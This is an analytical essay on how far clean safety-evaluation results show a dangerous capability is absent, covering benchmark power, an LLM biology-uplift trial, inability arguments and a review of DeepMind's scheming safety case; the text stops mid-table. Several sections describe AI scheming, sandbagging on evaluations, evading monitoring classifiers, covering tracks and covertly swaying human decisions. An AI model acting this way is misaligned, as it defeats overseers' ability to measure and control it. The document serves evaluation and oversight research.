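The formula applies both to prompts written in advance and to red-teaming campaigns in which an expert adapts each attempt to the last answer. Evidence can build up quickly in such a campaign. Kaur imagines one that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single clean campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds of danger by nine. A benchmark with the harm rates in her first example would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to do the same.

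Red-teamers usually report their attack success rate, which is at best an estimate of q1. If q1 is 0.9 and the campaign would also succeed against 90% of acceptable models, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a clean result is no evidence either way because it is equally likely from acceptable and unacceptable models. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.85, five clean campaigns still provide less evidence than one clean campaign with the same q1 and a q0 of 0.1. Kaur chose these numbers to illustrate the argument, and they do not describe any real procedure.

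A clean result can still be informative when q0 is high, if q1 is much closer to 1. Suppose 80% of harmless models could do some elementary task, but 99.9% of dangerous ones could. The likelihood ratio for a failure is then 0.001/0.2, or 1/200, so a failure would be strong evidence against danger even though a pass would be very weak evidence for it. OpenAI's canary thresholds for cyber skills are meant to work this way, since OpenAI calls those skills necessary but not sufficient. Their value depends on how rarely a dangerous model would fail.

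To estimate q1, evaluators need to measure how often the procedure detects the capability in a positive control, a reference model known to have it. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. Even a published rate could be too high for the model under test, since the reference model may show the capability more readily.

Detection power can also decline as models improve. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a case in which the detection rate drops suddenly to 0.1 once capability passes a certain level, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to design new tests. Beyond that level, evaluators increasingly underestimate the model's capability and become less likely to notice when it crosses a danger threshold. Detection power measured on last year's reference model may therefore overstate the test's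 power on this year's candidate.

Evaluators must also count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, basing each on the previous answer, has run only one trial. Another independent trial would mean starting again with a different expert or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting dependent prompts as separate trials.

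### How eight test suites measure up

Kaur audited eight widely used suites against these standards without running them on any model. She took the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the harm rates, so her results show what a suite of that size could establish, not how good its questions are. Most of the suites test whether a model will comply with harmful requests, but at least two don't. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Kaur rates them all on one scale because developers cite them to support the same kind of claim about releasing a model.

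None of the suites is large enough to compare two models reliably when the harm rate is 1%. The chance of detecting that one model has half the harm rate of another ranges from 14.9% for XSTest to 59.3% for the 2,100-prompt version of SafetyBench, and is 22.6% for AdvBench. Reaching 80%, a common target, would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate is easier. With 299 prompts, a model that does harm 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of a clean result, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. For the same assurance at a rate of 0.1%, evaluators would need about 3,000 prompts, more than any suite has. On StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, a model with that rate would get a clean result 73.1% of the time.

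These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if every prompt were an independent trial. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

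Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to make this correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. That number matters more to users, since they receive individual responses. In a preliminary review of nine such documents, Kaur found only one measure with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total.

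She recommends that developers report a calibrated upper limit on the harm rate instead of only saying that they saw no harm. If a model gave no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, its developer could claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. With no harmful answers to 2,100 prompts, the limit would be about 1 in 700. Developers can calculate these limits from data they already have.

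### Starting from the assumption that the model is dangerous

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses a more traditional statistical method. It reverses the usual presumption by requiring evaluators to establish that a capability is absent. They first choose a threshold p0, the success rate at which the capability would matter. They then assume that the model's true rate is at least p0 and run n trials. They may conclude that the rate is lower only if as few successes as they observed would have been very unlikely under that assumption.

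If p0 is 1% and the evaluators accept a 5% risk of error, they can draw the conclusion after 299 trials without a success, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If they see one success, they need 473 trials in total. This method puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, as advocates of affirmative safety want. A developer can meet this burden, unlike a demand for proof that no elicitation could ever succeed.

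Evaluators need more than 299 trials if they want acceptable models to pass. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, would complete 299 trials without a success only about 22% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive power curves, which show how often models with different true rates would pass a test of a given size. A developer can use them to avoid designing a test that nearly every model fails.

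They also describe a sequential test, in which evaluators update the likelihood ratio after each trial and stop once it crosses a limit. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-length test with the same guarantees. The limits must be set in advance, because an evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary test and stops when the results look good will wrongly declare capabilities absent more often than the stated error rate.

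Testing for more capabilities raises the chance of missing at least one. If ten capabilities were all present at exactly the threshold rate, and each independent test had a 5% chance of missing its capability, evaluators would miss at least one about 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, so each test has a 0.5% error rate and needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. The Simes correction is less strict. A developer who only wants to make the joint claim that all ten are absent needs neither correction, because if even one is present at the threshold rate, its test has at most a 5% chance of missing it.

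*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to look for new types of misbehaviour in about 700,000 simulated interactions. Under the rule, if no new type turns up ten or more times, we can conclude that none occurs at a rate above 0.00286%. A type occurring at that rate would turn up about 20 times on average, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten new types raises the total chance of error to 5%. But the calculation assumes that there are no more than ten new types and that the search recognises every type that occurs at least ten times, so the large sample doesn't help if the search overlooks a type altogether.

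Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations. Their abstract reports that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply, but it does not name the findings. The criticism is plausible given the sizes of the suites in Kaur's audit. However, it gives readers no reason to discount any particular evaluation until they know which ones it covers.

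### A null result from the laboratory

Researchers can plan for adequate power and still not get it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked with harmless materials for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without protocols or training in laboratory technique.

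The models available in the trial included Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5, and no safety classifiers blocked their answers. The trial is therefore unusually relevant to the question Anthropic left open when it protected Opus 4.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the people with language models, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) of those with the internet alone. By itself, that looks like a clean result.

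Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and chose a sample large enough to give the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks proved much harder than they expected. At the internet group's actual completion rate, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

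The trial used a 5% significance level, so it had a 95% chance of finding "no significant difference" if the language models had no effect. That chance was about 64% if the models doubled the odds of completion and 27% if they tripled them, which gives likelihood ratios of about 0.67 and 0.28 compared with no effect. The actual counts carry more information than the verdict, because the group with language models did slightly worse. Given nine completions in all, a split of four with the models and five without is 0.42 times as likely if the models doubled the odds as if they had no effect, and 0.16 times as likely if they tripled them. Someone who had thought a doubling 20% likely, with no effect as the only alternative, should lower that to about 9%. The same starting estimate for a tripling should fall to about 4%.

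The trial excludes some large effects fairly well. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and four completions out of 77 would be extremely unlikely if the true rate had been near the planned 40%. But a doubling is well within the interval, so the trial can't rule it out.

Other results from the trial point towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. That group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five laboratory tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates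 became apparent, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still more informative than the finding of no significant difference, and it suggests that some benefit is more likely than none.

These results don't show how much the models would help experts, or beginners who were better at using them. About 40% of the group with language models never uploaded an image to them, although much laboratory work is visual. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether a language model would help someone obtain them. The models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

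### How small a probability is small enough

Whether 4% is reassuring depends on what would happen if the suspicion were correct. Kaur expresses this with a loss ratio, L, which is the damage from releasing a dangerous model divided by the damage from delaying an acceptable one. A developer should release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than 1 to L. This is much the same as comparing p with C/H, but uses odds. The highest tolerable probability of danger is about 9% when L is 10 and about 1% when L is 100.

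By this standard, the results of the Hong trial do not show that Anthropic's precautions were unnecessary. If someone's probability for a tripling of the odds has fallen to 4%, they can dismiss the possibility only if L is below about 24, and people who worry about engineered pandemics put L far higher. The precautions also had smaller downsides than withholding the model, so they were worth taking even at a lower probability.

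The rule also determines how strong a clean result must be. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio that evaluators need is

τ = 1 / (L × odds before the test)

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. This regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts if the harm rate in question is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

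Testing for a more severe harm takes surprisingly little extra work, because the likelihood ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of trials. At a harm rate of 1%, a harm ten times as bad requires only about 457 more clean prompts, while a harm that shows up a tenth as often requires ten times as many clean prompts. On these assumptions, catastrophes are hard to test for mainly when the signs of them are rare.

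The starting odds also matter, and people disagree about them. Suppose another regulator has the same loss ratio of 100 but starts out thinking the model is only 1% likely to be dangerous. The required likelihood ratio is then 0.99, so this regulator would approve the release after almost any clean result, even one from very few prompts. The first regulator wants hundreds of clean prompts, although both agree about the test and how much risk to accept. Kaur asks developers to publish the loss ratio and the starting odds with the result, which would not settle such a disagreement but would show readers its source.

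### What more trials cannot add

All these calculations concern the rate at which a stated procedure produces harm, so a test that finds a harmful answer can still lower the odds that the model is dangerous, though this seems absurd at first. Suppose again that a dangerous model answers harmfully 1% of the time and an acceptable one half as often. The dangerous model would give about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so by Kaur's formula, finding only one cuts the odds of danger about sevenfold. But a single genuine example is enough to show that the model can produce a harmful answer.

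Kaur separates these questions. She says a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, however many trials there were, when the question is whether any elicitation procedure could get the harmful output. This concedes much of what Barnett and Thiergart argue, but it is too broad as a general rule. Kaur derives it for rare events, and a clean result from a procedure that gets the harmful output from most models capable of it would change the odds on this question too.

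A small addition to the formula shows how far it would change them. Let s be the probability that a model with the capability would never reveal it under the procedure, perhaps because the evaluators gave it the wrong tools or chose a poor proxy. Otherwise the model reveals it with probability q in each trial. If there are no false alarms, the likelihood ratio of n clean trials is

likelihood ratio = s + (1 − s) × (1 − q)^n

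More trials shrink only the second term, so the ratio never falls below s. In the earlier example of a loose proxy, 40% of the models with the dangerous capability lacked the proxy skill. Repeating that test forever would lower the probability of danger only from 20% to 9%. Even if s were only 0.05, the probability would stay above 1%, more than ten times the acceptable level for a harm 1,000 times as bad as a delay.

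Much of the disagreement between the statistical view and the lower-bound view is about the size of s. Kaur's likelihood ratio of about 1 corresponds to an s close to 1, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can justify a low value. More clean trials of the same procedure can't show that s is low, because a model that would never reveal the capability produces the same results as a model that lacks it. Evaluators have to try different procedures or find a reason to think that any model able to cause the harm would show that ability in this one. Kaur adds that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it recognises a test, this would limit the information that any combination of tests could provide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case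 risks, as one would expect if nobody can yet show that s is small.

A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompt that evaluators used. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks might still be close to what attackers send. Without some assumption linking test prompts to real ones, a clean result sets no upper limit on harm in use. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study mathematically when results on some tasks can guarantee performance on a family of tasks. In one setting they analyse, the number of tests required depends on how widely the environments differ.

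Even a low success rate may not protect against an attacker who can keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators also report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A clean result on 520 prompts is compatible with a success rate of 1 in 174. At that rate, an attacker who made 400 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, and at a dollar an attempt, each success would cost $174 on average. Irregular notes that this matters especially in hacking, where attackers can target many systems and retry without consequence. Evaluators who set a threshold for the success rate therefore need to know how many attempts an attacker could afford.

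## The view that absence can be argued from what the harm would require

Some researchers justify a clean result by identifying something that every way of causing a particular harm requires, then checking whether the model has it. They don't have to test each way separately. Weapons inspectors can reason like this about nuclear bombs. Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. If inspectors establish that a country has none and can't obtain any, they know it can't build a bomb of any design, including designs they have never seen or imagined.

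Applied to an AI model, the argument runs:

1. Every route to the harm requires component A.
2. The model lacks A.
3. Therefore no route to the harm is open to the model.

If both premises are true, the conclusion covers routes that nobody has tested or thought of, which repeating the same test could never do.

Researchers call a safety case of this kind an inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says that developers then relied mainly on such arguments to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. It counts a system as unable only if the system cannot do certain tasks even when no human tries to stop it. *Safety Cases* likewise requires that the system be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published it and removed every restriction.

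*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) confuses refusal with inability. It gives the example of a system that supposedly can't cause serious harm however people modify or use it, but the evidence it offers is that the system was trained to refuse, which further training could undo.

### What the argument assumes

Evaluators infer from a model's failure on proxy tasks that it lacks a component, because they can't observe the absence directly. This inference needs several assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three for models that already exist.

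One condition for this argument is comprehensive threat modelling, which means that evaluators must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, including ways that the model might find and they would not. This seems to defeat the purpose of the argument, which was to cover routes to harm that nobody has thought of. Evaluators could avoid the problem if they could show that the harm requires a particular capability without listing the routes. We know from physics, without surveying bomb designs, that a nuclear bomb needs fissile material. For AI, the evidence is usually a survey. OpenAI chose the three cyber skills it calls necessary by studying past incidents of severe harm, which shows that earlier attackers needed those skills but not that a new kind of attack would.

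Proxy validity is the assumption that a model which fails the proxy task must also fail the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this assumption would be false if a model could do the dangerous task in an unanticipated way that doesn't require the proxy skill. The assumption is safest when the proxy is easy. A model that can't write simple programs almost certainly can't write code with a sophisticated hidden back door. But current models write simple programs well, so that proxy can no longer rule out the dangerous ability. Evaluators therefore have to use harder tasks that models still fail, but a model might not need to pass those tasks to be dangerous.

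The remaining assumption is that elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify all three assumptions for misuse, but they see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own, which might use methods that don't depend on the proxy skills.

A simple inequality shows how these assumptions limit the conclusion. Let n be the probability that some route to the harm does not require A, and a the probability that the model has A although it failed the tests. A route can be open only if at least one of these is the case, so

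probability that a route is open ≤ n + a

If n is 5% and a is 2%, the probability is at most 7%. Better tests could reduce a to 0.1%, but the limit would still be 5.1%. Only a better understanding of the harm can reduce n.

If a harm requires two components, a model can be less likely to have both than to have either one. Suppose the harm needs both A and B, and after testing there is a 10% chance that the model has each. If these chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that it has both. If the same flaw in the tests could hide both components, that chance could be as high as 10%.

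The conclusion can also become outdated, so *Safety Cases* requires developers to show that the model will remain incapable of the proxy tasks as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. Barnett and Thiergart say that to extend the conclusion to the next model, evaluators would also have to track every input that improves capabilities, including computing power, data quality and changes in architecture, and accurately forecast the effects. They note that nobody has a track record of such forecasts, and that models may become dangerous before anyone can build one.

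Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless the experts thought the assumptions very likely to hold. The publication requirement is modest, since a careful developer should already have these justifications. The stopping rule is much more demanding because, if Barnett and Thiergart are right, it would currently amount to a ban on models that might be dangerous on their own.

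### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes an argument of this kind about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The paper argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

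Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, divide the argument into two parts. The first is that a misaligned model would need two capabilities to cause severe harm. It would need stealth, meaning that it could act without its overseers noticing as well as the most skilled humans could. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment, using them to get things done, and seeking out more. The second part is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities.

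DeepMind supported the high bar for stealth by comparing models to employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. A model under similar oversight would therefore have to be as stealthy as those people. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited what it called expert consensus.

The evidence that the model lacks these components came from 16 tests. Five concerned stealth:

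- "Cover your tracks" required the model to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it, and alter or delete the traces.
- "Classifier evasion" required it to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it.
- "Strategic rule breaking" tested covert strategy over a long task.
- "Oversight pattern" tested whether it could get around oversight.
- "Decision sabotage" tested whether it could influence a person's decision unnoticed.

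DeepMind compared the results with human performance, though it warned that its human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt". The other 11 tests concerned situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it could not complete its task without changing a configuration file. The rest involved repairing a broken tool or finding information in logs. DeepMind described the pass rate it set for these tests as somewhat arbitrary.

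Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on the most demanding tests of concealment and did not reliably show the behaviours the awareness tests looked for. But in tests of decision sabotage, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

The argument departs from the strict definition of inability because it relies partly on DeepMind's oversight. How much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it, so if DeepMind relaxed its oversight, Gemini could become dangerous without gaining any ability. The reviewers noticed this and asked whether DeepMind was really making a control argument, in which safeguards keep a capable model from causing harm.

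### Whether severe harm requires stealth

Six reviewers, with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. They examined it using Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a step of the argument. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. They then worked together to model the system, identify how it might cause severe harm, weigh the evidence and build counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for confirmation.

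To test the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, the reviewers looked for cases in which they had. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases somebody had access to a sensitive system and the usual controls failed, with no exceptional stealth involved.

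How much these cases weaken DeepMind's argument depends on what counts as severe harm, which its paper did not define. Elsewhere DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers chose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike meets that threshold, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the required $1 billion. Under a definition closer to DeepMind's, perhaps neither would count.

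Both incidents were also accidents. They show that ordinary controls can let through a harmful change that nobody is trying to hide, but not how often a saboteur could rely on this. A closer parallel, which the reviewers mention only briefly, is Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader deliberately hid unauthorised bets. DeepMind could reply that he must have been unusually good at hiding them, but a junior trader is not an obvious example of top human-level stealth.

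The employee comparison has other problems, several of which DeepMind itself listed. A model might act too fast for people to intervene, have more opportunities to cause harm than a person, or write code too sophisticated for its reviewers to understand. To save money, developers might also watch it less closely than they watch staff. Each of these would reduce the stealth the model needs.

Situational awareness is more plausibly necessary for deliberate scheming, since a model can hardly deceive its overseers without some grasp of its situation. But the model need not work everything out for itself, because its instructions, stored memory or a careless operator might supply the relevant facts. The reviewers also found that the sources DeepMind cited don't establish how much awareness is enough. One of those sources discusses ways a misaligned model could go wrong without any situational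 awareness.

DeepMind could defend the necessity premise by narrowing the kind of harm it refers to. If "scheming" means covert action, then by definition harm through scheming requires some ability to act covertly. But the conclusion then doesn't apply to harm that a model causes openly or by mistake. Similarly, a country without fissile material can't make a nuclear bomb, but it can still make a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. DeepMind's paper generally discusses scheming, yet its headline claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The evidence fits the narrower claim about scheming much better.

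### Six objections to the test evidence

Even if severe harm does require both components, DeepMind must show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one of them. The reviewers raise six objections to DeepMind's evidence for this.

Critics object that the model might have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but neither ruled it out nor took steps to prevent it. The objection matters particularly for tests of stealth and situational awareness, because a model would use those abilities to sandbag. A model could therefore fail the tests either because it lacks these abilities or because it has enough of them to fail on purpose.

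One complaint about coverage is that the 11 awareness tests amount to about three, since nine measure essentially the same thing. The tests also run in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up through memory or repeated use. This criticism seems correct, and treating the nine overlapping tests as separate resembles counting many prompts from one template as independent trials.

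The evidence on stealth is also weaker than it appears. The reviewers think only "cover your tracks" and "classifier evasion" meaningfully support DeepMind's claim, and they count "oversight pattern" and "decision sabotage" as weak evidence against the claim. A model might fail "strategic rule breaking" because it plans badly, which would reveal little about its stealth.

They also argue that testing a model from the outside can never provide enough assurance for a system that could cause severe harm. They say such systems typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion. To show that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 3 billion independent trials without a failure. The one-in-a-billion figure means little until someone specifies whether it applies to each task, each hour or each deployment. The objection also works better against statistical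 testing than against DeepMind's argument, which is meant to avoid the need for so many trials by showing that the model lacks something the harm requires. But DeepMind used ordinary tests to show that it was lacking, so its argument still depends on what those tests can establish.

Another objection is that a model might understand its situation but still fail the awareness tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. The reviewers are right that such a failure is poor evidence about awareness. It can still be evidence of safety, because a model that gives up easily would also struggle to carry out a long plan of sabotage. But the argument for safety would then rest on a weakness that DeepMind did not name and is presumably trying to fix.

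DeepMind did not explain why behavioural tests should be enough by themselves. Engineers in other safety-critical industries combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience and checks on the organisation that built the system. This objection is hard to answer when deciding whether to deploy a system, although meeting it would require kinds of evidence that AI developers may not yet know how to produce.

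The reviewers say that any one of these objections, if strong enough, would undermine the claim that the tests provide adequate assurance. Their own assessment is still more favourable than this list suggests. They find moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in use. They reach the same two verdicts about situational awareness. They give no numerical likelihood ratios, because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

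Much of the gap between moderate and weak support comes from what DeepMind tested. The reviewers modelled the deployed system as 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors, and say DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. Other components could supply some of what the model lacks, for instance by remembering facts between sessions or by splitting a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent.

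The reviewers also credit DeepMind with making a clear claim that avoids the harder task of proving the model is aligned, publicly releasing thoughtful tests, and being unusually open about its argument's weaknesses. They regard the gaps as typical of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. If it was research, some of their complaints about missing documents are too harsh, but the objections to the inference still apply.

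DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. In its paper, it had already answered some of the criticism in general terms by listing many of the same doubts and maintaining that the conclusion would hold in the near future. It limited the conclusion to Gemini 2.5 Pro and successors within about four months. The reviewers wanted it to say how large the remaining risks were and what would make the argument invalid sooner. This limit matters because situational awareness, planning and an understanding of other minds all make a model more useful, so DeepMind has commercial reasons to develop the abilities whose absence it was relying on.

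### How developers argued absence in 2026

Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, also starts from what the harm requires. Three weeks earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had described the threshold as functionally replacing rare expert talent and called such talent the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Anthropic said the weaknesses Opus 5.5 shares with Mythos 5.1 limit its ability to substitute for scarce experts. If a novel weapon requires rare expertise and the model can't supply it, a team without such experts can't use the model to develop one, even if Anthropic's tests never covered that weapon.

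The conclusion doesn't cover teams that already have some of the expertise. Anthropic's description of the CB-2 threshold once referred to helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a later version of Anthropic's policy requires that the model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helps experts and can't replace them could meet the earlier description and not the later one.

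A model can fall below CB-2 and still be of considerable use for making novel weapons, and Claude Mythos 5 may have been one. In June, Anthropic judged that it fell short of CB-2, though less clearly than earlier models had, but also thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic must also show that the weaknesses prevent the model from replacing experts. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic cited that model's unproductive self-checking and tendency to over-engineer. These sound more like bad working habits than gaps in knowledge, and a skilled user might correct them with better instructions or scaffolding. However, CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, and a team that lacks them may not notice when the model is over-engineering, so a weakness that only annoys a skilled team could stop this one.

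For Mythos 5.1, the evidence came mostly from exercises in which experts looked for strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Experts can assess a whole plan, which avoids some of the problems with narrow proxies. But perhaps fewer than ten experts took part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons, so one or two mistaken judgements could have affected the conclusion.

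Anthropic often supports a negative finding by comparing the new model with an earlier one. In May 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model. In June, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In July, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5, partly because that model was similar to Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests.

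The comparison is reasonable if the earlier model lacked the component and the tests would detect it in a new model. It is most convincing for Sonnet 5, which was weaker on every automated test. It is less convincing when the new model is about as good or slightly better, since small gains can add up. Mowshowitz accepts the comparison for Opus 5, provided its lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. But he objects that the tests of autonomy are saturated, meaning models already score near the maximum. Two models with full marks may still differ greatly in ability, so such tests can't show that the newer one is no more dangerous.

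These explanations are thin, but they improve on what developers often published in 2025. Critics often said that year that companies reported test results without explaining why the results implied safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on most of the biology tests for which OpenAI reported one. OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't explain how it had decided that o3 was still below that level. DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help users through the key bottlenecks in making weapons of mass destruction. That is a necessary-component argument in outline, but DeepMind supported it with results from six multiple-choice tests and no comparison with human experts.

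Anthropic named the missing component and the weaknesses that persisted, which gave critics something to dispute, but it still didn't say what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to what Barnett and Thiergart asked for. Its analysis of misalignment presents "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim and supports it in its own section. The report also claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation that they might be stronger than the company believes.

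### The forecast that inability arguments would fail

In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported the forecast and gave some reasons for it. Models had reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. On questions about correcting laboratory instructions, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75%, close to human experts' score of roughly 79%, two months after the benchmark appeared.

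The forecast was largely correct about the thresholds that developers were then trying to rule out. Developers made the precautionary decisions about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent within months. The evidence was stronger by April 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model had likely crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and had saturated many of the company's concrete evaluations.

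The prediction was wrong as a general one, since Anthropic was still using inability arguments in September 2026 for novel weapons and the automation of AI research. These arguments remained usable because they now applied to higher thresholds. Evaluators could at least check an inability argument about novices by giving novices a model and watching them work. It is much harder to check whether a model can replace a world-leading weapons expert, because few such experts exist and nobody can responsibly let them complete a weapon.

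Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that developers would eventually have to argue that a model can't do dangerous things while people are watching it closely. Anthropic's August report moves toward that kind of argument. Besides claiming that the models' covert capabilities are weak, it argues that the models are unlikely to be severely misaligned and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if they were.

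## When a hypothesis nobody considered should change the conclusion

Evaluators who rely on an inability argument or a proxy task can reach the wrong conclusion because they left out a hypothesis, such as another route to the harm. They may have known about it and set it aside, or it may be an unconceived alternative, a hypothesis that would explain the evidence but that nobody has formulated yet. Every investigation leaves out countless hypotheses, and most deserve no attention, so evaluators need a way to tell which omissions could change the conclusion.

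If an omitted alternative matters only when it predicts something different, evaluators need to say which prediction has to differ. They predict both how the model will perform in the test and what it will do in deployment, when people use it. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) uses a rule like this to count scientific theories. It treats the Copenhagen and de Broglie–Bohm versions of quantum mechanics as the same theory as long as both predict the same observations.

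### Predictions about the test and about deployment

The hypothesis that the model lacks the dangerous capability is the baseline. Any other hypothesis about the model may predict the same test result or a different one, and the same outcome in deployment or a different one.

| | Same as "no capability" in deployment | Different from "no capability" in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Same as "no capability" in the test | The test can't bear on it, and the decision doesn't depend on it | The test can't bear on it, but the decision depends on it |
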